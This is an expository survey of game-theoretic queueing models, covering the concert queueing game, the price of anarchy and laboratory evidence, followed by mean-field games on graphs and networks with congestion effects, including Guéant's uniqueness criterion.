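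If a cafeteria opens at noon and α = 2, β = 1 and μ = Λ = 1, serving everyone takes an hour. Arrivals run from −0.5 to 1, or 11:30 to 1:00. The first person waits half an hour at a cost of 2 per hour, for a total cost of 1. Someone who arrives at noon finds a third of the population in the queue and waits 20 minutes, for a total cost of (2 + 1)/3 = 1. The last person arrives at 1:00 and doesn't wait, but also has a total cost of 1.

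### Why the price of anarchy is exactly 2

A planner could tell each customer to arrive at the moment the server is ready for them. Nobody would wait, and completion times would be spread evenly between 0 and Λ/μ, so the average cost would be βΛ/(2μ). No schedule can do better, because the server works at full speed from the opening and waiting is zero. In equilibrium, each customer's cost is βΛ/μ. The price of anarchy is therefore 2 for any values of α, β, μ and Λ. In the cafeteria, the planner's average cost is 0.5 and the equilibrium cost is 1.

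The server works at the same rate in equilibrium as under the planner, so the average finishing time is the same. The extra cost is entirely from waiting, and it equals the total cost of lateness. It does not depend on how unpleasant waiting is. If α doubled to 4, the first customers would come at 11:45 instead of 11:30, everyone would wait half as long, and each customer's cost would still be 1. A faster server reduces the cost, which is inversely proportional to μ, but it does not change the volume of people in the queue at opening time, which is Λβ/(α + β), or a third of everyone in the example.

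The result also holds when people care about their place in the order, as with concert seats, rather than about the time. Replacing βτ by β times the volume of people served earlier only changes β to βμ in the formulas. This equivalence is specific to the fluid model. With finitely many customers, the order version needs its own analysis, which Ravner (2013) gives in *Equilibrium Arrival Times to a Queue with Order Penalties*.

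The general tools of mean-field games are less useful here than the direct argument. The guessing loop fails immediately. If people expect the planner's schedule, the best reply is to arrive at noon. If they expect everyone to do that, the best reply is to arrive just before noon, and so on. The monotonicity condition does not establish uniqueness either. For two arrival curves F₁ and F₂ that both keep the server busy, the integral in the condition equals (α + β)/(2μ) times the overall change in (F₁ − F₂)². The difference F₁ − F₂ is zero before anyone has arrived and after everyone has, so the integral is zero, but the condition guarantees uniqueness only when the integral is positive.

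Banning early arrivals does not necessarily lower costs. Haviv and Ravner consider a fluid model in which people gain no advantage by coming before the opening, because the server takes them in random order. In the cafeteria example, two-thirds of the population would then arrive exactly at noon, nobody would come for the next half hour, and the remaining third would arrive evenly between 12:30 and 1:00. Each person's cost would still be 1. A ban lowers costs only if β > α, when lateness matters more than waiting. Everyone then arrives at the opening, and the price of anarchy falls to 1 + α/β.

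Haviv and Ravner also describe a result by Platz and Østerdal for customers who cannot queue before the opening. Among all rules that keep the server busy, first come, first served produces the lowest welfare in equilibrium, because it rewards customers for rushing to the front. Last come, first served produces higher welfare.

### Customers who differ

Suppose there are several classes of customers, each with its own α and β. Jain and colleagues show that the classes arrive one after another, in increasing order of α/(α + β), which is high for people who mind waiting more than finishing late. While class i is arriving, the flow is μα_i/(α_i + β_i), the rate that keeps that class indifferent between arrival times. This flow is too slow to cancel what customers with a higher ratio save by coming later, so they arrive after class i.

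Suppose half of the cafeteria's customers have α = β = 1, and the other half have α = 2 and β = 1. The first half arrive between 11:15 and 12:15, and each has a disutility of 0.75. The second half arrive between 12:15 and 1:00, and each has a disutility of 1. The average is 0.875, compared with 0.5 under the planner's schedule, so the price of anarchy is 1.75. It is below 2 because the customers who wait outside longest are those who mind waiting least. The ratio cannot exceed 2 when all classes share the same β, and it is exactly 2 when they share the same α.

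The price of anarchy can be higher when both α and β differ among customers. Suppose a third of the customers are in a hurry and have α = β = 4, while the rest have α = β = 1. Since α/(α + β) is ½ for everyone, the two groups arrive mixed together, and each person incurs their own β, for an average of 2. A planner would serve the hurried third first and achieve an average of ⅔, so the price of anarchy is 3. Jain and colleagues prove that the ratio is at most 1 + √(β_max/β_min) and that some populations reach this bound. This example reaches it, since β varies fourfold.

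Haviv and Ravner consider the model's strict separation of classes implausible for many systems. With a continuum of types, the arrival rate instead rises gradually until the end.

### Splitting the crowd

An organiser can usefully impose the same separation. Suppose the organiser divides the cafeteria's identical customers into two equal groups and serves the second only from 12:30. Each group then plays its own smaller concert game. The first group arrives between 11:45 and 12:30, and each member's loss is 0.5. The second arrives between 12:15 and 1:00, and each member's loss is 1, as before. The first group is better off, the second is no worse off, and the average loss falls to 0.75.

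With n equal groups, group i has a cost of βiΛ/(nμ), and the average cost is βΛ(n + 1)/(2nμ). Dividing by the planner's βΛ/(2μ) gives a price of anarchy of 1 + 1/n, which is 1.1 for ten groups.

If the second group could be served from 12:15 instead of 12:30, there would be no gain. The first group would spread out over the early part of the original pattern, from 11:30 to 12:15, and the second would fill the rest. As the second group's opening time moves from 12:15 to 12:30, the price of anarchy falls linearly from 2 to 1.5. Jain and colleagues also expect the second group to lose a little when service times are random, because uncertainty about the queue builds up over the session.

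An organiser can obtain the same 1 + 1/n by giving each group priority over the next, which avoids setting opening times, or by charging for early service. A charge of 0.5 for joining the main queue before 12:30 makes people indifferent between the two halves of the session. Those who pay it also bear 0.5 in waiting and lateness, so every customer's total is still 1. The improvement is the revenue, which averages 0.25 per person and which the organiser can hand back. The charge replaces time that people would otherwise have spent standing in line, as in William Vickrey's 1969 model of commuters at a road bottleneck.

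*Strategic Arrivals to Queues Offering Priority Service* (Talak, Manjunath and Proutiere, 2017) studies an airline that sells priority boarding to earn revenue. Passengers have no seat numbers, and all of them arrive before boarding begins. Each passenger's cost is the expected number of people ahead plus a waiting cost that varies from person to person. With a single queue, those who mind waiting most arrive last. The airline then adds priority queues at higher prices, so passengers choose both a queue and an arrival time. Under some conditions on prices and preferences, there is a unique equilibrium, in which passengers divide into bands by how much they mind waiting and each band chooses a different queue.

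The airline needs very few queues. In one of the paper's numerical examples, its maximum revenue is 2.26 with two queues, one of them free, 2.46 with three queues, and 2.50 with four.

Talak and colleagues describe the concert game as a variant of the meeting game, for which they cite the lecture notes of Guéant, Lasry and Lions. But the incentives differ because people in a queue want to get in ahead of the others.

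### When nobody knows how many will come

The models so far assume that customers know the arrival volume Λ. *The Concert Queueing Game with a Random Volume of Arrivals* (Juneja, Raheja and Shimkin, 2012) lets the volume vary from day to day and assumes that customers know only its distribution.

Suppose the cafeteria's volume is 0.5 on half of all days and 1.5 on the others, still averaging 1, and the costs are as before. Busy days have three times as many customers, so a person who is hungry today should put the chance of a busy day at 75%, not 50%. In equilibrium, arrivals start at 11:15 and end at 1:30. The arrival rate is steady until about 12:16, when the server would first fall idle on a quiet day, and is roughly 30% lower after that. In general, the density is flat at first and then tapers off, because the later people arrive, the greater the risk that they are late when there was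 no queue to avoid.

The expected cost is 1.5 per customer, compared with 1 when the volume is always 1. A planner who knew only the distribution of the volume would spread arrivals evenly between noon and 1:30, for an average cost of 0.75, so the price of anarchy is again 2. Juneja and colleagues prove that it is 2 for any distribution of the volume. A planner who knew each day's volume in advance could reduce the average cost to 0.625, and the ratio relative to that cost is 2.4.

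Haviv and Ravner describe a fluid queue, studied by Ghazanfari and colleagues, in which people choose a target time but arrive at that time plus a random error, because their journeys are uncertain. Arriving early also carries a penalty. If the error is uniformly distributed, any symmetric equilibrium must concentrate the targets on several separate times, because no equilibrium has people spreading their targets continuously or all choosing the same one.

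### The game with N customers

Jain and colleagues showed that the queue converges to a fluid when arrival patterns are fixed in advance. This does not show that the equilibrium converges, since customers in a finite game might choose different patterns. They tested this by simulation, with α = 2, β = 1 and between 10 and 10,000 customers following the fluid pattern. In an exact equilibrium, one additional customer would face the same cost at every arrival time. In the simulations, the cost was flat before the opening and then rose towards the end of the session. With random arrivals and exponential service times, the rise became small at about 1,000 customers. It disappeared faster when arrivals were evenly spaced and service times varied less.

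Juneja and Shimkin (2012), in *The Concert Queueing Game*, then solved the game for a finite number of customers, N, whose service times are independent and exponentially distributed with mean 1/μ. Each customer chooses a probability distribution of arrival times, and τ now denotes the time at which service starts rather than ends. Juneja and Shimkin prove that the game has exactly one Nash equilibrium, in which all customers use the same distribution G. The proof excludes by assumption only very contrived distributions, those broken into infinitely many separate pieces within a finite time.

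An equilibrium need not be symmetric. In the fluid model, equilibrium determines only the total flow, so half the population could always come early while the other half came late. Haviv and Ravner give an example with two customers who care only about waiting and cannot come before the opening. If the server admits people for long enough, one customer coming at the opening and the other at the close is an equilibrium.

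The equilibrium distribution in the finite concert game follows from the same trade-off as before, with one correction. Let P₀(t) be the probability that a customer who arrives at time t finds the system empty. After the opening, coming a little later saves waiting at the rate α if the server is busy. If it is idle, there was no wait to save, and the delay simply adds to lateness at the rate β. The average saving is α(1 − P₀) − βP₀, or α − (α + β)P₀. The other N − 1 customers arrive at the rate (N − 1)G′(t), and each one who gets in ahead costs (α + β)/μ. Balancing the two gives

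(N − 1)G′(t)/μ = α/(α + β) − P₀(t) for t ≥ 0.

No one is served before the opening, so the equation has no P₀ term there and arrivals are uniform up to time 0. The density then drops abruptly, by an amount proportional to the probability that nobody else has arrived yet. It later reaches zero at the last possible arrival time, when P₀ equals α/(α + β). After that the system can only become emptier, so nobody has a reason to arrive later.

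The equation is hard to solve because P₀(t) depends on the whole history of arrivals, which requires tracking the joint probabilities of how many customers have come and how many are still in the system. Juneja and Shimkin start from a guess of the share who arrive before the opening and integrate forward. The guess is too low if the arrival density reaches zero before the total probability reaches one, and too high if the total reaches one while the density is still positive. For exactly one starting value, the density reaches zero just as the total reaches one.

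The two-customer case has an explicit solution. The comparison below uses α = 2 and β = 1, and sets the average service time in that case to 30 minutes per customer so that the total expected work is an hour in both cases.

| | Two customers | Fluid |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest arrival | 11:26 | 11:30 |
| Latest arrival | 12:37 | 1:00 |
| Chance of arriving before noon | 75% | 33% |
| Equilibrium cost per person | 1.12 | 1 |
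| Planner's average cost | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Price of anarchy | 2√5 ≈ 4.47 | 2 |

The fluid model approximates the earliest arrival time and the cost well, but almost everything else poorly. Much of the difference in the price of anarchy comes from the planner rather than the customers. Juneja and Shimkin's planner watches the server and calls the second customer as soon as the first has finished, so nobody waits and the server is never idle. They also mention a planner who must fix both appointments in advance. That planner would book the second customer for 12:33, at an average cost of about 0.52, and the price of anarchy would then be 2.13. In the fluid model the two planners are equivalent, because service times are known in advance.

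Juneja and Shimkin prove that the price of anarchy, measured against the planner who watches the server, is above 2 for every N. The planner's average cost is β(N − 1)/(2μ), so it is enough to show that the equilibrium cost exceeds β(N − 1)/μ. Suppose it did not. Then the share of customers arriving before the opening would be no larger than in the fluid model, and some customers would still be arriving at time (N − 1)/μ. But a customer arriving then has a lateness cost of β(N − 1)/μ and also expects to wait, since there may be a queue. Their total cost would exceed the supposed equilibrium cost, which is a contradiction.

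### How fast the finite game approaches the fluid

As N grows, with time rescaled to match, the equilibrium converges to the uniform fluid pattern and the price of anarchy converges to 2. The key step is to show that P₀ is negligible for most of the session. During that time the expected queue is proportional to N, while random fluctuations in arrivals and services are only of order √N, so the queue is very unlikely to be empty. Juneja and Shimkin prove that P₀ is at most 1/N until shortly before the end, when the expected queue is short and the fluctuations matter.

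The bounds in their theorem limit the error in the first and last arrival times, as a share of the session's length, to order log N/√N. The theorem's opening line instead gives log N/N, which shrinks faster. For N = 10,000, the first expression is about 0.09 and the second about 0.0009. The proof supports only the slower rate, because the fluctuations it controls are of order √N. The true error may be smaller than this upper bound, but the guarantee is weaker than the 1/N correction to people's targets in the meeting model.

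Haviv and Ravner single out this result because most work on arrival games starts from the fluid model and solves the game only there. Juneja and Shimkin solved the finite game first and then took the limit, as Lasry and Lions did when they first derived mean-field games. Juneja and Shimkin suggest that their results may be related to that theory, and they place the concert game midway between static and fully dynamic games. Time is essential to the game, but each customer makes a single decision before anything happens, so there is no value function to compute backward from the end and no Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation.

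Jain and colleagues called their game non-atomic, an older term meaning that each player has zero weight. In *Strategic Arrivals into Queueing Networks*, Honnappa and Jain (2011) extend it to several parallel queues. Customers choose both an arrival time and a queue, and all the queues finish at the same moment. They remark that equilibria of this type "have been called mean field equilibria", and that name fits the definition used for the road and meeting examples.

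### Do people arrive this way?

Haviv and Ravner review a series of laboratory experiments, typically with university students who choose arrival times anonymously and are paid according to how the queue turns out. Rapoport and colleagues ran the first in 2004. Four groups of 20 played many rounds of a game close to Glazer and Hassin's, with fixed service times, a grid of time slots and no queueing before the opening. Players wanted only to keep their waits short. Theory predicts a rush at the opening, then a lull, then a nearly even flow until closing time. Participants' combined choices followed this pattern closely, but individuals did not randomise as the equilibrium prescribes.

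A second experiment, by Seale and colleagues, allowed people to queue before the opening and had similar results. When participants saw everyone's choices after each round, their combined behaviour approached the equilibrium much faster. Later experiments with a server that takes customers in batches also agreed with theory, except when the batch size was random and participants knew only its distribution.

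The mismatch between individuals and the aggregate is not a serious problem for the model, because customers care about the queue they will meet, and habitual early and late arrivers can produce the same queue as people who all randomise. Juneja and Shimkin likewise interpret the equilibrium as describing what customers expect of each other, rather than each customer drawing a time at random.

The predictions did less well in very small groups. In *Strategic Behavior and Social Outcomes in a Bottleneck Queue*, Breinbjerg, Sebald and Østerdal (2014) had groups of three players choose when to arrive at a facility that serves one person at a time. As in the concert game, the players were impatient and disliked queueing, but they could not arrive before the opening. The experiment compared three rules: first come, first served; last come, first served; and random order. The published version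 reports that arrivals were more dispersed under last come, first served, as theory predicts, but Haviv and Ravner judge the overall fit to be poor under all three rules. Participants spread out more than predicted and crowded the opening less, especially under first come, first served and random order, and as a result they did better than in equilibrium.

The experiments with 20 players tested games that penalized only waiting, so they provide little evidence about whether real customers trade waiting against lateness at a constant rate. Haviv and Ravner note that researchers studying arrival games have given limited attention to data from real queues. They propose recording arrivals at a service with fixed opening hours over many days and choosing the α and β whose equilibrium best matches the observed pattern. In the fluid model, the share of customers already waiting when the doors open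 should equal β/(α + β), which makes the ratio of α to β easy to estimate.

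## Moving around a graph with crowded nodes: Guéant's equations

Customers in the arrival games choose once and then wait their turn, but visitors to a museum can keep moving between rooms as the crowd shifts. Guéant (2014), in *Existence and Uniqueness Result for Mean Field Games with Congestion Effect*, studies a general game of this kind, in which a continuum of players moves around a *graph*, a finite set of N nodes connected by one-way edges. The mean field is the list m = (m_1, …, m_N), where m_i is the share of the population at node i.

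A player at node i chooses a rate λ_ij ≥ 0 for each edge from i to another node j. A rate of 0.2 per minute means that the player jumps to j with probability 0.2·dt in a very short time of dt minutes. The timing of each jump is therefore random. This noise is idiosyncratic, so it averages out, and the flow along the edge is exactly λ_ij·m_i per minute.

Guéant's players maximise a payoff instead of minimising a cost. A player at node i receives f(i, m) per unit of time, minus a moving cost L(i, λ, m) that depends on the chosen transition rates λ, and receives a final payoff g(i, m) at time T. All three functions may depend on the whole distribution m, so crowding at a distant node can affect a player's payoff. The main assumptions are that L is strictly convex in the rates, which makes the best choice unique, and that it grows faster than linearly when the rates are large, so that moving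 infinitely fast is never optimal.

### The 2N equations

Let u_i(t) be the highest expected payoff still to come for a player at node i at time t. Jumping from i to j changes this by p_j = u_j − u_i, the gain from the jump. The Hamiltonian, still the best net rate of gain from moving, is now

H(i, p, m) = max over λ ≥ 0 of [Σ_j λ_j p_j − L(i, λ, m)].

The best rate for the edge to j is the derivative of H with respect to p_j. For instance, if moving at rate λ along an edge costs ½λ², the best rate equals the gain when the gain is positive, and is zero otherwise.

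Each node has one Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation,

du_i/dt + H(i, (u_j − u_i), m) + f(i, m) = 0, with u_i(T) = g(i, m(T)),

where the bracket lists the gains for all edges leaving i. Going backward from T, the value of being at i builds up from two sources, the payoff f for staying there and the net gain H from being able to leave.

Each node also has one Kolmogorov equation,

dm_i/dt = Σ_j λ_ji m_j − Σ_j λ_ij m_i, with m(0) given.

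The first sum is the flow into i from nodes with an edge to i, and the second is the flow out. The rates in both sums are the best ones from the Hamiltonian, so the values u determine how the population moves.

Together these make 2N ordinary differential equations, half with a condition at time T and half with a condition at time 0. Ten rooms give 20 equations, regardless of how many people are in them.

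Guéant (2011), in *From infinity to one*, proves that a solution of the equations gives an equilibrium. The proof considers a single player who uses other rates while the population keeps to the solution. At every moment, those rates give a net gain of at most H, so the player's expected total payoff is at most u_i(0), which the best rates attain. This proof is for moving costs that do not depend on crowding. The 2014 paper omits the argument for the more general case, but notes that it poses no technical difficulty when the solution is smooth.

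### Why an equilibrium exists

Guéant treats the guessing loop as a map from one path of distributions to the next and looks for a fixed point, as Cardaliaguet does in the proof for continuous space. To apply Schauder's theorem, Guéant first has to show that a single bound on the rates holds for all guesses.

The bound comes from a *comparison principle* for two functions u and v, with the guess m held fixed. Suppose that u is no higher than v at time T and that, going backward in time, u grows no faster than the equation specifies while v grows at least that fast. Then u never exceeds v at any node.

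To see why, suppose that u exceeds v somewhere, and look at the node and time where the excess is largest. At every other node the excess is no larger, so a jump away from this node gains at least as much under v as under u. Since rates cannot be negative, larger gains never lower H. Going backward in time from this moment, v therefore grows at least as fast as u, so the excess cannot grow. Guéant subtracts a small term ε(T − t) from the excess to get a contradiction unless the largest excess occurs at T, where u does not exceed v.

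Comparing the true values with functions that change at a constant rate then gives

|u_i| ≤ max|g| + T·(max|f| + max|H(i, 0, m)|).

The values have the same bound for every guess, so the rates are also bounded and the shares can change only at a limited speed. By Ascoli's theorem, paths with a common speed limit form a set with compact closure. The map is continuous and the set of all possible paths is convex, so Schauder's theorem gives a fixed point.

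This argument works on a graph of any shape, whether or not players dislike crowds. The theorem therefore also applies to players who seek crowds, though there may then be several equilibria.

### One sum, computed in two ways

For uniqueness, take two solutions (u, m) and (ũ, m̃) with the same starting distribution, and define

S(t) = Σ_i (u_i − ũ_i)(m_i − m̃_i).

Guéant computes the change in S between 0 and T in two ways. The direct way uses only the endpoints. S is zero at the start, because the two distributions agree there. At time T the values equal the final payoffs, so

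S(T) = Σ_i [g(i, m) − g(i, m̃)](m_i − m̃_i).

If players dislike crowding at the end, this quantity is zero or negative. This inequality is the monotonicity condition with the sign reversed, because g is a payoff, not a cost.

The other way is to differentiate S, substitute the 2N equations and integrate from 0 to T. The payoffs f contribute

−∫ Σ_i [f(i, m) − f(i, m̃)](m_i − m̃_i) dt,

which is positive if players strictly dislike crowding and the two paths differ. All the remaining terms come from moving. Call their total J. If J cannot be negative, the change in S would have to be both positive and at most zero, so the two paths must be the same. The comparison principle then shows that the values are the same as well.

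Guéant's theorem also requires the final payoff to satisfy the strict form of the condition, which rules out a game with no final payoff. The proof works without this requirement, because if g is zero then S(T) is zero, and the strict condition on f is enough.

When moving costs do not depend on crowding, J is never negative because H is convex in the gains. *From infinity to one* already covers this case. Crowding that makes movement harder adds terms to J, and Guéant's matrix criterion is a condition for keeping J non-negative.

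### The matrix criterion

Guéant draws a straight line between the two solutions and writes J as an integral along it. Let x_i = m_i − m̃_i be the difference in the share at node i, and let y_ij be the difference in the gain from jumping from i to j. Writing H_i for the Hamiltonian at node i, the quantity under the integral is

−Σ_ij (∂H_i/∂m_j)·x_i x_j
+ Σ_i m_i Σ_jk (∂²H_i/∂m_j∂p_k)·x_j y_ik
+ Σ_i m_i Σ_jk (∂²H_i/∂p_j∂p_k)·y_ij y_ik.

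The top line measures how crowding changes the benefit of being able to move, and the middle line measures how it changes the rates people choose. The bottom line is never negative because H is convex in the gains. Uniqueness follows if the whole expression is non-negative for all differences x and y, all distributions and all possible gains.

Guéant states this as the requirement that a large matrix be positive semidefinite. The cross derivatives from the middle line appear in the matrix twice, once above the diagonal and once below, so each copy needs a factor of ½. Otherwise, multiplying out the matrix counts the middle line twice. The published paper has these factors, but they are missing from one version of the preprint, which Guéant (2011) first posted under the same title. The condition without them still guarantees uniqueness, but it is stronger than the proof needs.

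The difference matters even in simple cases. Suppose that leaving node i at rate λ along an edge costs ½(1 + κm_i)λ², so people find it harder to get out of a crowded room. The number κ measures how much harder. For one edge with a positive gain p, and with s = 1 + κm_i, the expression becomes

(κp²/2s²)·x² − (κm_i p/s²)·xy + (m_i/s)·y².

An expression ax² + bxy + cy² with positive a and c is never negative if b² ≤ 4ac. Here that condition simplifies to κm_i ≤ 2(1 + κm_i), which always holds. The expression is also never negative with several edges, so the criterion gives uniqueness for any strength of slowing, provided that f satisfies the strict monotonicity condition. If the middle term is doubled, the condition becomes κm_i ≤ 1. With κ = 2, this fails when any node holds more than half of the population.

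Guéant assumes that the best rates are continuously differentiable functions of the gains. With this cost, the rate is p/s for positive gains and zero for negative ones, so it has a kink at p = 0 and does not quite meet the assumption. The argument still works because, along the straight line between two solutions, the gain on an edge either crosses zero at a single point, which does not affect the integral, or stays at zero, in which case the edge contributes nothing.

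Results for continuous space confirm the factor of ½. *Mean field games with congestion* (Achdou and Porretta, 2017) uses a condition of Lions's with the same structure. When the Hamiltonian is p²/(2m^α), the paper's condition for uniqueness is α ≤ 2. The graph criterion gives the same limit with the factors of ½ and only α ≤ ½ without them.

### When the crowd is at the destination

Suppose instead that crowding slows people entering a node, so that moving from i to j costs ½(1 + κm_j)λ². The top line of the expression then contains a positive multiple of x_i·x_j, with no x_i² or x_j² to balance it. This product is negative if one solution has more people at i and fewer at j than the other. If all the y terms are also zero, the whole expression is negative, however small κ is, so the criterion can never guarantee uniqueness for this kind of slowing.

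The reason is that a crowd at j's entrance lowers the value of being elsewhere but does not harm the people already at j. This makes being at j relatively more attractive, which is the opposite of what monotonicity requires. The equilibrium may still be unique, because if players dislike crowded nodes strongly enough, the contribution of f can outweigh the negative terms in J. Guéant's criterion does not cover this case because it puts separate conditions on the payoffs and on the moving costs.

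Adding slowing at the source does not solve the problem in general. It contributes a positive multiple of x_i², but when people at j do not want to leave, a large enough x_j of the opposite sign still makes the total negative. This limitation matters because Guéant considers the model interesting mainly for allowing moving costs that depend on crowding at both ends of an edge. The existence theorem does cover such costs.

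### An example with two nodes

Suppose a door connects two rooms. At time 0, 60% of people are in room 1 and 40% are in room 2. The payoff in room i per unit of time is −m_i, minus ½(1 + κm_i)λ² for moving at rate λ. The game ends at T = 2 with no final payoff. Since there is no penalty for staying put, the value of being in either room is always between −2 and 0.

Let e = m_1 − ½ be the excess in room 1, and let w = u_2 − u_1 be the gain from moving to room 2. People in room 1 leave at the rate w/(1 + κm_1), and nobody in room 2 wants to move. The four equations reduce to two:

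de/dt = −w·m_1/(1 + κm_1),

dw/dt = −2e + w²/(2(1 + κm_1)), with w = 0 at time T.

Near an equal split, m_1 is close to ½ and w² is small enough to ignore. The equations then simplify to de/dt = −w/(2 + κ) and dw/dt = −2e, and combining them gives

d²e/dt² = r²e, with r² = 2/(2 + κ).

At time T the gain from moving is zero, so e has stopped changing. The solution with this property is

e(t) = e(0)·cosh(r(T − t))/cosh(rT),

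where cosh is the hyperbolic cosine. The table gives the final split from this formula. The other two rows come from solving the full equations.

| | κ = 0 | κ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Final split between rooms 1 and 2 | 52.7 / 47.3 | 54.6 / 45.4 |
| Gain from moving, at the start | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| Rate of leaving room 1, at the start | 0.18 | 0.11 |

The approximation is good even for a 60/40 start. The full equations give a final share for room 1 that is only about 0.2 percentage points lower for κ = 0 and 0.1 lower for κ = 2.

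When people leave more slowly, room 1 stays crowded for longer, so each person gains more by moving. But the higher cost of moving outweighs this extra gain, so people still leave more slowly. The rooms never become equally full in either case, because shortly before the end a person who moves has little time left to enjoy the emptier room, and the rate of leaving falls to zero.

The criterion guarantees that the equilibrium is unique for each of the two values of κ. Without the factors of ½, the criterion would fail at the start for κ = 2, because room 1 then holds 60% of the population.

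### Equilibrium as a planner's problem

When κ = 0, a single planner could produce the same movements as the players. *From infinity to one* treats *potential games*, in which the payoff at each node is the derivative of one function F with respect to the share at that node. Guéant shows that the population follows an equilibrium path if a planner controls everyone's rates and maximises F minus the moving costs, plus a similar function for the final payoff. This replaces the many players' problems with one deterministic problem, which may still be hard because the planner's value function depends on all N shares.

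In the two-room example, F is −½(m_1² + m_2²), which is half the population's total payoff from crowding, −(m_1² + m_2²). The same factor of ½ appeared in the example of Pigou's narrow road.

A planner who maximised the actual total would even out the rooms faster. In the same approximation, r would be √2 instead of 1, and the final split would be 51.2/48.8 instead of 52.7/47.3. People deciding whether to leave room 1 ignore the fact that moving would relieve more people there than it would inconvenience in room 2, so too few move.

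The reduction assumes that the cost of moving does not depend on crowding. Achdou and Porretta point out that games in continuous space generally cannot be recast as a single control problem when the crowd slows movement. Without the usual tools for optimisation problems, direct results on existence and uniqueness become more important.

### Later work on finite-state games

Guéant's 2N equations give values only along the path that the population follows. *From infinity to one* also gives N *master equations*, whose unknowns U_i(t, m) are the values at each node for every possible distribution m. Evaluating U_i along the equilibrium path gives u_i. The extra values are needed when there is common noise, which can take the population to a distribution that nobody predicted. Guéant explained this use but did not treat common noise.

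In parallel, Diogo Gomes, Joana Mohr and Rafael Souza studied continuous-time games with finitely many states in a 2013 paper, including how they arise as the limit of games with finitely many players. Erhan Bayraktar and Asaf Cohen (2018) and Alekos Cecchin and Guglielmo Pelino (2019) used master equations to analyse that limit. In 2021, Bayraktar, Cecchin, Cohen and François Delarue added common noise of a type borrowed from population genetics.

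Gangbo, Munoz and colleagues (2026), in *Master equations with an individual noise on finite state graphs*, work in the opposite direction, starting with differential equations on a graph and then looking for the game. Each edge has a weight, and players jump at random along the edges even if they do nothing, so some of the noise does not come from their choices.

The flow that players can steer along an edge also depends on the shares of players at both ends, a and b. In the paper's main example, it is proportional to their *logarithmic mean*, (a − b)/(log a − log b), which is 0.49 for shares of 0.6 and 0.4 and falls to zero if either node is empty. In Guéant's model, the flow along an edge is the chosen rate times the share at the source alone.

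These equations involve logarithms of the shares, which are undefined when a node is empty, so Gangbo and colleagues first prove that no node can empty out. If a node were nearly empty, random jumps from its neighbours would refill it unless they were nearly empty too. The same is true of their neighbours, and so on across the graph. But the shares add up to one, so some node always holds a substantial part of the population, and draining it takes time. The smallest share can therefore shrink at most exponentially and never reaches zero.

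With this bound, they prove that the equations have a smooth solution. Uniqueness follows from computing the same sum S in two ways. Gangbo and colleagues state the required condition as an inequality between two pairs of distributions and gains, not as a matrix, so there are no cross blocks to count twice. They require only the weak form of monotonicity for the final cost. They also show that the master equations have exactly one smooth solution as long as every node is occupied, without having to specify what happens when a node is empty.

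To interpret a solution as an equilibrium, they have to assume that the resulting jump rates are not negative, a condition that Guéant builds in from the start. They expect this assumption to hold when the graph is a fine grid that approximates continuous space. If neighbouring points are a distance h apart, random jumps occur at a rate of order 1/h² and the players' steering changes this rate by only order 1/h, so the total stays positive for small h. They leave the rigorous proof of this limit open.

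Crowding can affect how long a move takes as well as its cost. *Optimization Frameworks & Learning Algorithms for Discrete-Time Mean Field Games* (2026) describes a traffic model in which a driver's state is the current road link and the number of time steps left before the driver can move on. The share of drivers on a link determines how long those entering it must wait. The game still has finitely many states, but the mean field now changes the transitions between them.

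Some papers on "network" mean-field games have a different subject. In *Graphexon Mean Field Games on Large Network Limits* (2026), each node has its own large population, whose members stay there, and the network determines which populations affect each other.

### When players also occupy the edges

In a graph model, players jump instantly from one room to another. This is reasonable if corridors are short, but not if people spend most of their time in them. The meeting problem on branching corridors let players walk continuously along the edges, but its special structure reduced it to heat equations. Camilli and Marchi (2015) say they were the first to treat general mean-field games with this kind of movement, in *Stationary Mean Field Games systems defined on networks*.

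The model describes the long run, in which the distribution of people no longer changes and players minimise their average cost per unit of time. Each edge has its own noise level and equations for the value u and the density m. The junctions have the same Kirchhoff conditions as in the meeting problem, except that the slopes of u are weighted before they are added up. The weight for edge j is the fixed probability β_j that a person at the junction enters that edge, which can differ between edges.

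These conditions don't determine how the densities on different edges compare where they meet. Camilli and Marchi derive this relation by multiplying the equation for small changes in u by m and integrating along every edge. The boundary terms at a junction cancel if the density just inside each edge is proportional to β_j/ν_j, where ν_j is the strength of the noise on that edge. If two corridors are equally noisy and people enter the first with probability ⅔ and the second with probability ⅓, the density just inside the first is twice that just inside the second. If people are equally likely to enter either but the first is twice as noisy, the density just inside the first is half that just inside the second, because random movement carries people away from the junction faster there.

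For their theorems, Camilli and Marchi assume that the probability of entering an edge is proportional to that edge's noise, which makes the density continuous at every junction. They solve the equations for u and m separately, combine them with a fixed-point argument, and adapt the classical uniqueness proof. The uniqueness proof carries over from a single region to a network because the junction conditions on u and m are matched to each other.

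Achdou, Dao and colleagues (2018), in *A Class of Infinite Horizon Mean Field Games on Networks*, removed that assumption. In their model, people can favour some corridors over others regardless of the noise, and the density generally jumps at a junction. Standard methods for differential equations on networks rely on functions that are continuous there, so Achdou and colleagues look for u among continuous functions and for m among functions with the prescribed jumps. They prove that a solution exists and, under suitable assumptions, that it is unique. They also allow a wider range of crowding costs than Camilli and Marchi did.

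## Walking through a crowd that slows everyone down

On Guéant's graph, a crowded room can be harder to leave. In continuous space, the same effect occurs at every point of the floor, and each step takes more effort where the crowd is denser. Lions introduced games of this kind in his lectures, and researchers later tested a related but simpler model on real crowds.

Suppose that walking at velocity v through a crowd of density m costs ½(1 + m)^a·|v|² per unit of time. The exponent a measures how quickly crowding makes movement harder, and a = 0 gives the basic model. Let p be the slope ∇u of the remaining cost. Moving at velocity v then brings a net gain of −p·v − ½(1 + m)^a·|v|², which is greatest at v = −p/(1 + m)^a. The Hamiltonian is the gain at that velocity,

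H(m, p) = |p|²/(2(1 + m)^a).

For a given slope, crowding therefore divides a person's speed by (1 + m)^a. The table uses |p| = 1 and also shows the flow, which is density times speed.

| Density m | Speed, a = 1 | Flow, a = 1 | Speed, a = 2 | Flow, a = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.06 | 0.19 |

With a = 2, the flow peaks at m = 1 and then falls, because the loss of speed outweighs the larger number of people. Traffic engineers measure a similar curve on roads, where the peak is the road's capacity. Appert-Rolland and Barbaro (2025), in *Macroscopic pedestrian dynamics modelling*, review such measurements and conclude that no single curve fits all pedestrians, who can still squeeze past each other at densities that would stop cars.

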